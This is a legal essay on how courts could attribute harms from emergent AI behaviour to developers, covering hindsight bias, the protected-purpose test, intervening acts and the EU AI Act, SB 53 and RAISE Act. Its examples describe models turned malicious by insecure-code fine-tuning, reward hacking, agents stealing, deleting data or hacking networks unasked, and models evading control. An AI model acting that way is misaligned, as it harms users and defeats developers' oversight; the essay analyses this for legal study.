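Judges and jurors know that the harm happened, which makes it seem more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those who were told that the British had won gave it 57%. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, and they still rated the outcome they had been told about as too likely.

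Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) tested for the same effect in a legal decision. One group decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Another group read parallel evidence after a flood and decided whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. Only 24% of the first group thought the precaution necessary, but 57% of the second group found the city negligent. Warning some participants about hindsight and advising them to think about other ways events could have turned out made no significant difference.

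The effect is usually smaller than this. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) reviewed 95 studies and found a modest average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. But AI cases may be especially prone to it, because a good explanation makes a surprising result look obvious. Once someone has heard why training a model on insecure code can make it malicious, it is hard for them to imagine not having expected it.

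If telling jurors to ignore the outcome doesn't work, the court can at least give them evidence that predates it. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4, for example, put the rate of calculator hacking far too low. Without the forecast, a juror might assume that OpenAI must have expected the fault to be common because it turned out to be. The forecast shows that OpenAI expected it to be rare, but it also proves that the company knew about this type of behaviour before release.

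A forecast is useful only if nobody can change it or choose it afterwards. A developer that privately made 20 forecasts could produce the one that suited its defence. Marin avoided this by publishing its prediction before the training run. A developer that wants to keep its forecasts secret could deposit all of them with an outsider on a fixed date. It could do the same with its evaluation logs, which record the tests it ran, the model version and the results. Even honest forecasts show only what the developer expected, and a careless developer may have expected too little.

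Courts could also copy Fischhoff's design. An expert who doesn't know what happened could read the developer's file as it stood at release and estimate the chance of each of several possible harms, only one of which occurred. It may be hard to find a qualified expert who hasn't heard of the case in the minority of cases that are famous.

If nobody ran a test, the logs won't contain its result, but an expert can run it later if the developer has kept the version it released, using only methods that existed at the time. The expert should fix the questions and scoring in advance, without having read the conversation that led to the lawsuit, because anyone who has read it will know exactly what to ask.

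## How to apply the protected-purpose test

A developer that carelessly ignores a known danger may not have to pay for the resulting harm if the rule it broke exists to prevent a different kind of harm. German courts made this a general limit on liability in 1958, in a dispute over a motorcyclist's legal bill.

### The motorcyclist's legal bill

A car turning left off a main road collided with an oncoming motorcycle. A court convicted the car's driver of negligently causing bodily harm. Another court fined the motorcyclist 30 marks for speeding, but after an appeal he was acquitted for lack of evidence. The car's driver had meanwhile died of unrelated causes, so the motorcyclist claimed his defence costs from the widow. The trial court allowed four-fifths of the claim, an appeal court rejected it, and he took the case to the BGH.

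In *BGHZ 27, 137* (1958), the BGH rejected the claim without deciding whether the bad driving had caused the costs. It held that even adequate causation was "not decisive". Crediting the jurist Ernst von Caemmerer, it asked instead whether the damage lay within the area that the broken rule protects. Courts already asked this when a defendant had broken a protective statute, and the BGH now also asked it under section 823(1) of the Civil Code, the general provision on injuries to body, health and property.

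Medical costs, repair costs and lost earnings fall within that provision because they result from the injury or the damage to the vehicle. The defence costs, however, resulted from the suspicion that the motorcyclist had committed an offence. The court reasoned that every citizen runs the risk of prosecution, even a driver who has no accident. The claim might well have passed the adequacy test, since a collision makes the drivers much more likely to face prosecution.

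The BGH also noted that section 823(1) does not protect a person's wealth as such. Under German law, the accounting firm that lost £18,000 and the user who lost his savings would therefore have to rely on a contract or another rule that protects money.

### The sheep and the shotgun

English judges had reached a similar result in 1874. Petersen, in *Gorris v. Scott*, describes how a storm washed a man's sheep off a ship. An order made under the *Contagious Diseases (Animals) Act 1869* required shipowners to keep animals in pens, and this shipowner had not. Pens would have kept the sheep on board, but their owner lost his case because the order was meant to stop infection, not drowning. The Act's preamble made that purpose plain.

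American lawyers call this idea the risk rule. Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, quoted in *New Duty and Causation Analysis* (Reynolds and Scales, 2010), limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. For Steenson (2023), the key question is whether the harm was of the same general type as the harm risked. The Restatement gives the example of a hunter who hands his loaded shotgun to a child. The child drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter isn't liable for the broken toe, because what made his act careless was the risk that she would shoot someone.

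The Iowa Supreme Court retold this example when it adopted the rule in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009). A couple had taken a trampoline apart and left the pieces unsecured about 38 feet from a road. A few weeks later a storm blew the top onto the road, and a motorist swerved and rolled his car. The lower courts had ruled for the couple because they thought the accident was unforeseeable. The Supreme Court sent the case to trial. It said a judge should first consider all the harms that could make the conduct careless, and then check whether the actual harm is among them.

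### The four steps

Suppose the model fine-tuned on code with hidden security holes gives malicious advice that injures a user instead of costing him his savings.

1. Identify the violated duty. The claimant says that the developer should have screened the code for security holes.
2. State the danger that the duty addresses, without mentioning the accident. Programmers might use insecure code from the model, and criminals might then break into their software.
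3. Ask whether that danger materialised. It did not, since nobody broke into anything, so the claim fails.
4. Ask whether keeping the duty would have prevented the harm. It probably would have, because screening would have removed the code that made the model malicious. That isn't enough to save the claim.

The sheep case is similar because pens would have saved the sheep, but from a danger that the pen requirement wasn't meant to prevent. Conversely, if the sheep had died of a disease they caught before boarding, they would have died from a danger the requirement was meant to prevent, but pens would have come too late to save them.

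The user would do better to rely on a different duty, such as a duty to test the finished model for harmful advice. Much of the argument in court will therefore be about which duty the developer broke.

### Whether keeping the duty would have helped

The fourth step is harder than it looks, because there is often more than one way to comply with a duty. Puppe's lecture *Negligence and responsibility in German Road Traffic Law* (2002) gives the example of a man who drives to work with a broken indicator. While he waits at a junction, an inattentive driver runs into the back of his car. The crash would still have happened if he had repaired the indicator, but not if he had taken the tram. Both would have been lawful, so a court can reach either answer by choosing which one to compare with what he did.

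Puppe thinks German courts have done that. In a Bavarian case, a drunk driver was doing 160 km/h when an overtaking car touched his, and his passenger died in the crash that followed. Even a sober driver would have lost control. The court convicted him anyway, reasoning that a drunk driver should go no faster than 80 km/h. Puppe points out that the law doesn't allow a drunk driver to drive at 80 either.

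A claimant can make the same flawed argument against an AI developer by saying that it could have kept its duty to test by not releasing the model, which would have prevented every harm the model caused. Puppe avoids this problem by considering only the unlawful feature of the conduct and asking whether a full explanation of the accident must include it. An explanation of the crash at the junction must include the presence of the man's car, but not its broken indicator. Likewise, if no reasonable test would have revealed a model's fault, an explanation of the injury must include the release but not the missing test.

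A further problem arises when someone else was also careless. In one of Puppe's cases, a motorist drove too close to a stationary bus and killed a child who ran out from behind it. The motorist went free because he might have hit the child even at the proper distance. By the same reasoning, the child's mistake wouldn't count either, because a car so close to the bus might have hit him even if he had stepped into the road carefully.

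Suppose a developer fails to test a medical model and so omits a warning, the hospital using the model never reads such warnings, and a patient is harmed. Each says that its own care would have made no difference, the developer because the hospital would have ignored the warning, and the hospital because the warning was missing. Puppe would ask what would have happened if both had taken care. The patient would have been safe, so neither excuse works. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped a test should not be able to argue that it would have ignored a bad result.

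### A duty to search for unknown capabilities

The protected-purpose test usually helps defendants, but it can also defeat the defence that nobody could have foreseen a model's capabilities. Suppose the developer has a duty to search each new model for unnoticed dangerous capabilities. Such a duty exists because models acquire abilities that nobody designed or expected. If the developer skips the search and the model then breaks into a company's network, the harm results from the danger the duty was meant to address, so proving that the ability was unexpected does little to help the developer.

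*The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a note in the Texas Law Review, quotes the American judge Richard Posner making the same point, that intervening acts do not excuse a defendant whose duty was "precisely a duty to protect against ordinarily unforeseeable conduct". A hospital that fails to watch a patient it knows to be suicidal is still responsible if the patient harms himself, as is a zoo that lets a tiger escape if the tiger hurts someone.

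The comparison isn't perfect, because the zoo knows that it has a tiger. Another of Posner's cases, *Beul v. ASSE Int'l, Inc.*, summarised by LexPlug, is a closer parallel. An organisation that placed exchange students with families failed to monitor a girl whom a member of her host family was sexually abusing. Its representative never asked the school how she was doing. A jury could infer that asking would have revealed the girl's many absences and brought the abuse to light. The organisation was liable because it had a duty to look for trouble, and would probably have discovered the abuse if it had looked.

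A search for hacking ability is not meant to prevent libel, so skipping it doesn't make the developer answerable for its model's false statements about people. A developer that searched properly and found nothing has broken no duty, whatever its model does later. The duty to search still depends on general foresight, since nobody would have to search if experience gave no reason to expect dangerous surprises.

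But the main dispute then becomes whether the search would have succeeded. Suppose the duty required 2,000 trials of a model's hacking ability, and that finding the ability would have led to a repair with a 90% chance of preventing the break-in. If the ability appears in one trial out of 1,000, the search would have had about an 86% chance of finding it, and so about a 78% chance of preventing the break-in. If it appears in one trial out of 10,000, those figures fall to 18% and 16%. A court that asks whether the search would more likely than not have prevented the break-in would accept the first claim and reject the second.

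Unpredictability can therefore still help the developer, but only if the ability was hard to detect. This is easier to check than whether somebody could have imagined the ability, because an expert can take a saved copy of the model and run the search that the developer didn't. A search that would have failed could not have protected anyone, so victims of the best-hidden dangers get no compensation, even though that may seem perverse.

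The claimant must show more than that searches usually help. In *Vonzell Scott, Sr. v. Wendy's Properties, LLC*, a man sued over a shooting at a restaurant. Wendy's own security manager testified that guards deter crime, but the company argued that more security would not have prevented this shooting. A developer can similarly argue that testing is generally worthwhile but would have missed this ability.

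The outcome may then depend on who has the burden of proof. According to Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, courts often require the defendant to show that the harm would have happened anyway. That seems fair when a developer has skipped a search, since the developer's omission is the only reason the claimant lacks the results.

### When someone else's decision comes in between

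In *BGHZ 58, 162* (1972), impatient drivers damaged a footway to get past a collision involving a Dutch army lorry. Nobody could identify the drivers, so the city tried to recover its loss of 1,736.58 marks from the German state, which was legally responsible for the lorry.

The city lost, but not because the drivers had broken the law on purpose. The BGH accepted that a person who creates the opportunity for a wrong can still be liable when someone else commits it deliberately. A careless motorist who knocks a van's cargo onto the road must also pay for any of it that thieves take. The operator of a car can even be liable when a joyrider kills someone with it.

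The impatient drivers, however, had stopped safely and then chose to drive on. The blocked road only gave them a motive, so they alone were "masters" of the damage. The lorry driver had a duty not to make other vehicles swerve onto the footway to avoid a crash, but he had no duty or power to restrain people who were tired of waiting. The court also worried about where liability would end, since the operators of the other car in the collision, and perhaps of a parked car nearby, might also have had to pay.

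It is not obvious why the thieves are different, because they also act freely and take advantage of an accident. Perhaps the difference is that the collision took the goods out of their owner's control, whereas the footway was as protected as before. The city might have won if it had alleged that the driver left the lorry in the road longer than he had good reason to, because the court said he could have been liable for that.

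Section 34 of the Restatement addresses similar questions in American law, and Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) describe it as an application of the general risk rule. If an independent act or a force of nature also contributed to the harm, the defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. Courts used to be more lenient to defendants when the person who intervened had acted deliberately. In one old case in the Texas Law Review note, a railway company that had spilled gasoline into a street would have been liable if a man had ignited it while lighting his cigar, but not if someone had ignited it on purpose. Most courts now ask whether the act was foreseeable, whether or not it was deliberate.

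**Users.** A criminal's use of a model to rob a firm does not prevent attribution to the developer if the developer failed in a duty to test for abilities that criminals could exploit, because that duty is meant to prevent such crimes. If the developer's only fault was to reward useless look-ups, the robbery is unrelated to that fault and can't be attributed to the developer on that basis.

Users can also harm themselves. In *BGH NJW 1991, 3275*, a policeman injured in a road accident had to leave the force and became a programmer, soon earning more than before. Some 18 years later he left for a job with his brother's firm, the venture failed, and his income fell below police pay. The BGH agreed that the accident was an adequate cause of this loss, but held that the other driver's insurers did not have to cover it because he had taken charge of his own career. For liability to end this way,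 the court required "a clear break" that outsiders can see.

A user who follows malicious financial advice makes no such break, because the advice is the reason for his choice. If he recovers and two years later loses his remaining money by investing in a friend's failing restaurant, the developer is not responsible for that loss. A user's suicide is a choice only in a much weaker sense, and if the developer had a duty to protect suicidal users, it can no more use that choice as a defence than Posner's hospital can. The developer has a stronger argument against someone who knowingly takes a risk for no good reason. Puppe gives the example of two motorcyclists who race each other illegally. If one dies, the survivor is not responsible, because the other could have protected himself. The same could apply to a user who knows that an agent repeats paid requests and switches off its spending limit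 to see what happens.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may remove its safeguards. If the developer published the weights and had a duty to consider what others could do with them, the removal of safeguards is one of the dangers that duty addresses. If instead the fine-tuner's own data gives the model a tendency it never had, testing the original model would not have revealed that tendency, so the developer's failure to test does not explain the injury.

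A fine-tuner may also try to repair a fault and do it badly. In another case from the Texas Law Review note, a farmer's tractor broke a "road closed" sign in the middle of a road. The township put the sign back lower and at the side of the road. An accident happened a month later, and the court held that the township's poor repair had relieved the farmer of liability. A fine-tuner that knows about a fault and takes on the job of correcting it is in much the same position as the township, but a fine-tuner that never learned of the fault has not taken on that job.

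**The model itself.** Some writers have suggested that a learning system could become so unpredictable that its own behaviour would interrupt attribution. The law firm Baker Botts reports that some AI developers have tried this defence, which California now forbids. Other jurisdictions also have good reasons to reject it. When the BGH left the city to pursue the drivers, it assumed that they were people who owed the city money, even if nobody could find them, whereas a model owes nobody anything. The developer also had a duty to control the model's behaviour, so it can't use that behaviour as a defence, just as a zoo can't use its tiger's. A developer can still argue that no proper search would have revealed the behaviour, but that argument is about the developer's duty, not the model's independence.

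### Liability without a broken duty

Under strict liability, the judge asks whether the harm came from the special danger for which the law imposes the liability. The claimant does not have to show that anyone broke a duty, so the judge cannot ask what the duty was for or whether keeping it would have prevented the harm.

German road traffic law makes the operator of a motor vehicle strictly liable for damage caused by its operation. In *BGHZ 29, 163* (1959), a lorry had broken down on the autobahn, and the inattentive driver of another lorry ran into it at night and was killed. The owner of the first lorry sued the driver's heirs for his whole loss but recovered only half, because his own lorry had also posed a danger. Older decisions had treated a vehicle that could no longer move under its own power as no longer in operation. The BGH disagreed, because a vehicle standing on a fast road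 is a typical danger of modern traffic and may be more dangerous than a moving one.

The footway decision shows where such liability stops. The army lorry also counted as in operation while it blocked the road, but the damage came from other drivers' impatience, not from the special danger of lorries. The American mink decision is similar. Blasting upset the mink, which then ate their young, but blasting is dangerous mainly because it can throw debris and bring down buildings, not because it upsets animals.

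Suppose a legislature made developers strictly liable for AI agents because such agents act in ways that nobody specified. An unexpected purchase or a deleted database would then be an example of the special danger, so the developer could not avoid liability by showing that it was a surprise. If a delivery robot's battery caught fire, the victim would need to rely on another rule, because batteries can also catch fire in machines that don't learn. But this limit would exclude very little, because almost everything an agent does could be described as acting in unspecified ways. Product liability is narrower, because the claimant must prove a defect and the judge can ask what danger made the product defective.

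### Whether judges invent the purposes

Puppe asks how anyone can "ask a norm what it intends to prevent", since rules have no intentions. She argues that without a method for finding a rule's purpose, lawyers appeal to purpose only to correct results they dislike. In one of her cases, two cyclists were riding one behind the other at night without lights, and the first collided with a third cyclist at a crossing. If the second cyclist had used a light, the third would have seen the first in time. Most German scholars say that the purpose of a bicycle light is not to illuminate other people's bicycles. Puppe agrees that the second cyclist is not responsible, but objects that nobody explains how they know what the light's purpose is.

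Her own explanation relies on causation. For someone to be responsible for a harm, the circumstances that created their duty must have contributed to it. The second cyclist needed a light only because he was riding there, and the collision can be explained without mentioning him. Suppose a company fails to test its model before selling it, as it should have, and the published results would have led a rival to fix a similar fault in a different model. If the rival's model then hurts someone, the first company is not responsible, because its own model played no part in the injury.

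Puppe adds that a rule can only be meant to prevent harms that it generally makes rarer. A motorist speeds through a village, and after the limit ends he hits a cyclist who crosses too close in front of him. Had he kept to the limit, he would not yet have reached that spot. But slow driving in villages doesn't generally prevent accidents further along the road, and he could have been there at the same moment by setting off earlier. The same reasoning explains the earlier example, in which a developer released a model a month too soon, without finishing a security test, and a user followed bad medical advice during that month. The developer could lawfully have had the model on sale that day if it had started work sooner.

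These repairs replace much guesswork, but they don't explain the motorcyclist's case. Careful driving presumably reduces the number of people prosecuted after collisions, so a test based on frequency alone would have allowed his claim. The BGH had to make a value judgment about which interests the law protects.

Evidence from before the accident can make the judgment less arbitrary. Parliament stated the purpose of the 1869 Act at the beginning of the Act. When the duty comes from a professional's advice, English courts look at the purpose for which the client needed the advice. Linklaters' *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* reports a 2021 UK Supreme Court decision that accountants had to pay the cost of ending financial contracts their client would not have made with correct advice. The court said it judged the purpose of the advice objectively. Two lower courts had reached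 the opposite result, so the purpose isn't always obvious even when judged objectively.

Judges can also reinterpret a rule's written purpose. In the autobahn case, the BGH was prepared to accept that the lawmakers of 1908 had chiefly feared fast-moving vehicles, but it applied their rule to a stationary vehicle because traffic had changed. It could reasonably say that the aim was still to protect road users. Developers should expect similar reasoning when a court decides whether a rule written with chatbots in mind covers agents.

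The other common objection is that the test only renames a result the judge has already chosen, which fits the legal realists' view of proximate cause as described in *Proximate Cause Explained*. When Iowa adopted the risk rule, the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation predicted that juries would decide cases as before, since they would still have to consider how foreseeable the harm was. That may be true of most accidents, but the test is not just a test of foreseeability, because the sheep's owner and the motorcyclist both lost their cases even though they could have argued that the harm was foreseeable.

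Wright makes a different criticism, arguing that American courts' decisions do not follow the risk rule. In his view, the courts ask whether the harm occurred while one of the foreseeable risks was unfolding, before the hazards it created had subsided. Suppose a developer skips a test for hacking ability, the model breaks into a hospital's computers and shuts them down, and a nurse who can't see the records gives a patient the wrong dose. A judge applying the risk rule strictly might object that the test was meant to prevent break-ins, not medical errors. Under Wright's approach, the developer would be liable because the break-in was still having effects. A judge could reach the same result under the risk rule by describing the danger as harm from disabled computers, so the rule's outcome again depends heavily on how the danger is described.

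Supporters' best reply is that the test holds a judge to reasons already given. The Iowa court described the test's aim as keeping liability within the reasons for imposing it. A judge who calls a developer careless for skipping a security test has to explain what the security test was for, and cannot then stretch that explanation to cover bad medical advice. This works less well with a general duty of care, because the same judge may define the duty and its purpose together, already knowing what went wrong. A written rule leaves the judge less room to fit the purpose to the harm, especially if its text names the dangers it is meant to prevent.

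## What the duties on AI developers are meant to prevent

European and American AI laws list some of the dangers that developers must guard against. Most of these dangers are disasters, such as an attack on a power grid, so the laws offer little to someone who suffers a more ordinary harm. European product liability law does cover ordinary accidents, but only if they injure people or damage certain kinds of property.

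The table sorts some emergent behaviours by whether they fall within the dangers that each set of duties names.

| Duty | Danger named in the text | Inside | In doubt | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for the most advanced general-purpose models | Widespread harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | A model learns to break into networks, and criminals use it | A companion chatbot encourages self-harm | An agent wastes one firm's money |
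| SB 53 (California) and the RAISE Act (New York) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through certain conduct | An agent attacks a power grid unasked, and hundreds die | An agent steals a small sum | A companion chatbot encourages self-harm |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights in listed uses | A recruitment system favours younger applicants | A credit-scoring system turns down a solvent applicant | A chatbot gives malicious advice about savings |

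### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, the company must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce possible systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

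The purpose of these duties therefore depends on what a systemic risk is. The definition in Article 3(65) has three parts:

1. The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on society as a whole, on fundamental rights, or on public health, safety or security.
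3. It can spread at scale through the products and services that other companies build on the model.

A hacking ability that the developer didn't design easily fits the definition. Recital 110, which explains it, lists major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors among the dangers, and includes misuse among the conditions that influence them. A criminal's involvement therefore doesn't exclude the harm from the rule. Even the robbery of a single firm may be covered, because the third part of the definition requires the risk, rather than the individual injury, to be able to spread at scale. A model that can break into thousands of networks poses such a risk, and the robbed firm is one of its victims.

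It is harder to say whether the companion chatbot case fits the definition. One user's death could likewise be part of a widespread danger to public health if the model has millions of users. The obstacle is the first part of the definition, since much weaker models can also drift into encouraging self-harm. The family would have to show that this model was more dangerous because of something only the most advanced models do well, such as persuading people over months of conversation.

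The accounting firm's loss from paying for 9,000 useless look-ups is almost certainly not one the duties are meant to prevent. For it to count, the firm would have to show that so many businesses had suffered the same waste that it affected the EU market as a whole.

The words "actual or reasonably foreseeable" also limit when a developer can use surprise as a defence. Before any harm occurs, a developer has to consider only the effects it could reasonably foresee. Once a harmful effect is occurring, the developer has to include it in the next assessment even if nobody foresaw it.

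### Looking for risks that are not on a list

The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out how a company can meet Article 55. Breaking the Code is not in itself illegal. But the Act lets signatories rely on the Code to show that they comply, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate.

Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that they must also list risks from broad types such as public health, public security and fundamental rights. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, which helps the chatbot user's family.

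The Code also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours and emergent properties. This comes close to the duty to search for unknown capabilities, under which a developer would not be able to defend itself by saying that its model's hacking ability was unexpected.

Open-ended testing, however, is meant only to help developers understand systemic risks. Suppose a developer skipped testing that would have revealed both that its model could hack and that it tended to repeat paid requests. A company whose network the model broke into could rely on the failure to test. The accounting firm could not, because the duty to test was not meant to prevent its kind of loss, just as the owner of the drowned sheep could not rely on the missing pens.

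Developers must also consider how others will use the model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* applies to models, not to the systems that companies build from them. But signatories accept that their assessments should cover, "as reasonably foreseeable", the software that others may build the model into and the computing power available to it. A developer that expects customers to connect its model to payment systems has therefore assessed too little if it tests the model only as a standalone chatbot.

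According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must repeat the process before a significant update and continue until every identified risk is acceptable. A developer that did everything properly at release can therefore break this commitment a year later.

The duty to report incidents protects the people whom later incidents might harm. A signatory to the code has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A late report cannot have caused the harm it should have disclosed, because that harm had already happened. But it might be a cause of the tenth such harm, if a prompt report would have led the authorities to intervene after the first.

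### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53 (2025), requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", to follow what they have published and to report serious incidents. It defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on an advanced model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

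- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The statute requires both the scale of harm and one of the three kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* instead lists the death toll and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives. That reading would make the law much broader, covering any model that escaped its user's control, however little damage it could do.

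The duties therefore cover autonomous hacking and escape from human control, two of the emergent behaviours that safety researchers fear most, if the potential damage is large enough. They do not cover the companion chatbot, because encouraging self-harm is not on the list of conduct and because 60 suicides after 60 separate conversations would be hard to describe as a single incident.

A risk that nobody could foresee is not a catastrophic risk under this definition, so a developer doesn't break the law by leaving it out of its plans. California's duty to assess risks is narrower in this respect than the Code's, which includes a search for the unexpected. California's duty to report is broader than its duty to assess, because it covers any case where loss of control over a model kills or injures someone, even if nobody could have foreseen it.

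New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a different standard, a "critical harm" of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

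Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the final version adopts California's definition. Wiley's summary differs slightly, counting evasion of control only if it happens in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Either way, the change widens the law's purpose. A 2% chance that a model will cause a disaster is a foreseeable and material risk, but few people would call the disaster a probable consequence.

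Both states' laws exclude some harms. According to Wiley, the definition in the New York law leaves out risks from information that is already public. A developer would not have to plan for a criminal who uses its model to look up published instructions, for example. The definition also leaves out harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute".

An agent that steals £5,000 from one customer without anyone's instruction is a harder case. Its conduct is on the list, but the loss is far below the threshold. The customer could argue that the threshold only determines which risks developers must plan for, and that his loss came from the same danger on a smaller scale. The developer could reply that the legislature chose to deal with disasters and left smaller thefts to the existing law, which seems the stronger argument.

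The customer cannot sue under SB 53, because only California's attorney general can seek its penalties, but could sue for negligence and point to the breach as evidence. Under California's Evidence Code, a breach of statute creates a presumption of carelessness only if the statute was designed to prevent that kind of injury and to protect a group that includes the victim. A victim of a small theft would probably fail this test, which is very close to the German protected-purpose test.

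### Duties for high-risk uses

The AI Act's other main set of duties depends on what a system is for, not on how capable it is. These duties apply to AI used in recruitment, credit scoring, education and other sensitive areas, and in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, check the training data for bias and allow for human oversight. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which the system learns from its own biased outputs.

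These duties are therefore clearly meant to prevent a recruitment system from coming to favour younger applicants, even if nobody designed the bias. The credit-scoring system is a harder case. Turning down a solvent applicant because of her ethnic origin violates a fundamental right, but if the system turns her down by mistake, she has lost a loan, and it is doubtful whether the duties exist to protect her from that.

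These duties often do not apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, because another company builds the recruitment system. If an employer uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants, the employer counts as the provider under the Act.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month. If a biased system rejects a job applicant before the recruitment duties apply, the applicant has to rely on other rules, such as discrimination law.

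### Whether an injured person can sue over a breach

The AI Act gives injured people a right to complain to the authorities but no right to compensation. In Germany they may be able to use section 823(2) of the Civil Code, under which anyone who culpably breaks a law that protects other people must pay for the resulting harm. Unlike section 823(1), it can cover purely financial loss, such as the losses of the accounting firm and the user who lost his savings.

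German courts first ask whether the law that the defendant broke protects individuals or only the public. They then ask whether it protects people like the claimant from the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act passes the first test, and its text supports both sides. Under Article 1, the Act's purposes include ensuring "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights", but also improving the internal market and encouraging the use of AI.

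Developers can cite the EU Court of Justice's 2017 decision on breast implants (C-219/15). A French manufacturer had filled implants with cheap industrial silicone and then gone bankrupt. A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, the inspection company that had certified the manufacturer's quality controls. The court agreed that the inspections were meant to protect patients, but held that a directive does not automatically give patients a right to damages just because it imposes duties of supervision and aims to protect them. The inspector's liability depended on national law. By the same reasoning, the aims in Article 1 would not be enough for a claim against an AI developer.

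Injured people can cite the EU court's 2023 decision on defeat devices (C-100/21), which are settings that weaken a car's emission controls in ordinary driving. A Mercedes owner had claimed compensation from the manufacturer. The emission limits were meant to keep the air clean, and in 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) had refused to treat the rules as protecting buyers from an unwanted purchase. The EU court held that the rules also protect individual buyers, because buyers rely on the certificate that comes with every new car, in which the manufacturer declares that the car meets the rules. Three months later the BGH changed its position and allowed buyers to claim between 5% and 15% of the price, even if the manufacturer had only been careless.

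The defeat-device case is the closer parallel for high-risk systems, because their providers, like carmakers, must declare that each product complies with the law. TÜV Rheinland, the inspection company in the implant case, was only checking someone else's work. The implant case also helps developers less than it seems to, because it left the decision to national courts. In 2020 the BGH held, in a health insurer's suit against TÜV Rheinland, that the German rules on these inspections protect patients under section 823(2).

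A claim based on Article 55 is much weaker. The developer of a general-purpose model reports on systemic risks to the EU's AI Office and gives its users no certificate about them. The definition of systemic risk also refers to "public health" and "the society as a whole", as one would expect in a law that protects the public. A claimant can answer that the definition also mentions fundamental rights, which belong to individuals. But the user who lost his savings would still have to show that the duties protect people from bad investments, and nothing in the text suggests they do.

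The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made such claims easier. Courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output if the defendant had broken a duty "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred" and the link was reasonably likely. Claimants would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage, but many would have avoided the hardest part of proving causation, which is connecting a careless training choice to what the model did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

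The withdrawal is weak evidence that Europe did not want private claims for breaches of the AI Act, though some developers may cite it as such. The Act was already law when the Commission announced the withdrawal, which did not change section 823(2).

### Product liability for software that learns

Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new law on defective products, doesn't require the claimant to show that anyone was careless. In October 2026, the German parliament passed a law to implement it (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*), and the new rules apply from 9 December. They cover apps, cloud services and AI systems.

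Under the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundestag, 2026), a person can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, and some losses of property and data. The bill covers damage to property unless the owner uses it exclusively for work, and loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. For example, a family can claim if an agent unexpectedly deletes their photographs. The accounting firm can't claim because it is a company, and the user who lost his savings can't because the bill doesn't cover lost money.

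A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people may expect. Article 7 of the Directive lists circumstances that a court must consider, including the effect of any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after the product goes on sale. One of the Directive's recitals says that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it does. The reasons attached to the Bundestag bill are more cautious: courts should only take such a design into account when they decide whether the product is defective.

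This provision fits Matthias's lift better than it fits most language models. If a model already tended to give malicious medical advice when it was released, it did not acquire that tendency afterwards, so the victim has to rely on the general test and argue that people may expect a chatbot not to give such advice. The developer can then raise the development-risk defence. An agent that builds up a memory of its user and changes its behaviour over several months fits Article 7 much better.

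The bill's other criteria help some victims. The court must consider the needs of the product's intended users and its foreseeable uses, which can include misuse by children. A warning doesn't rule out a defect, so the developer of a companion chatbot popular with teenagers could not avoid liability just by stating in its terms that the chatbot may behave unexpectedly.

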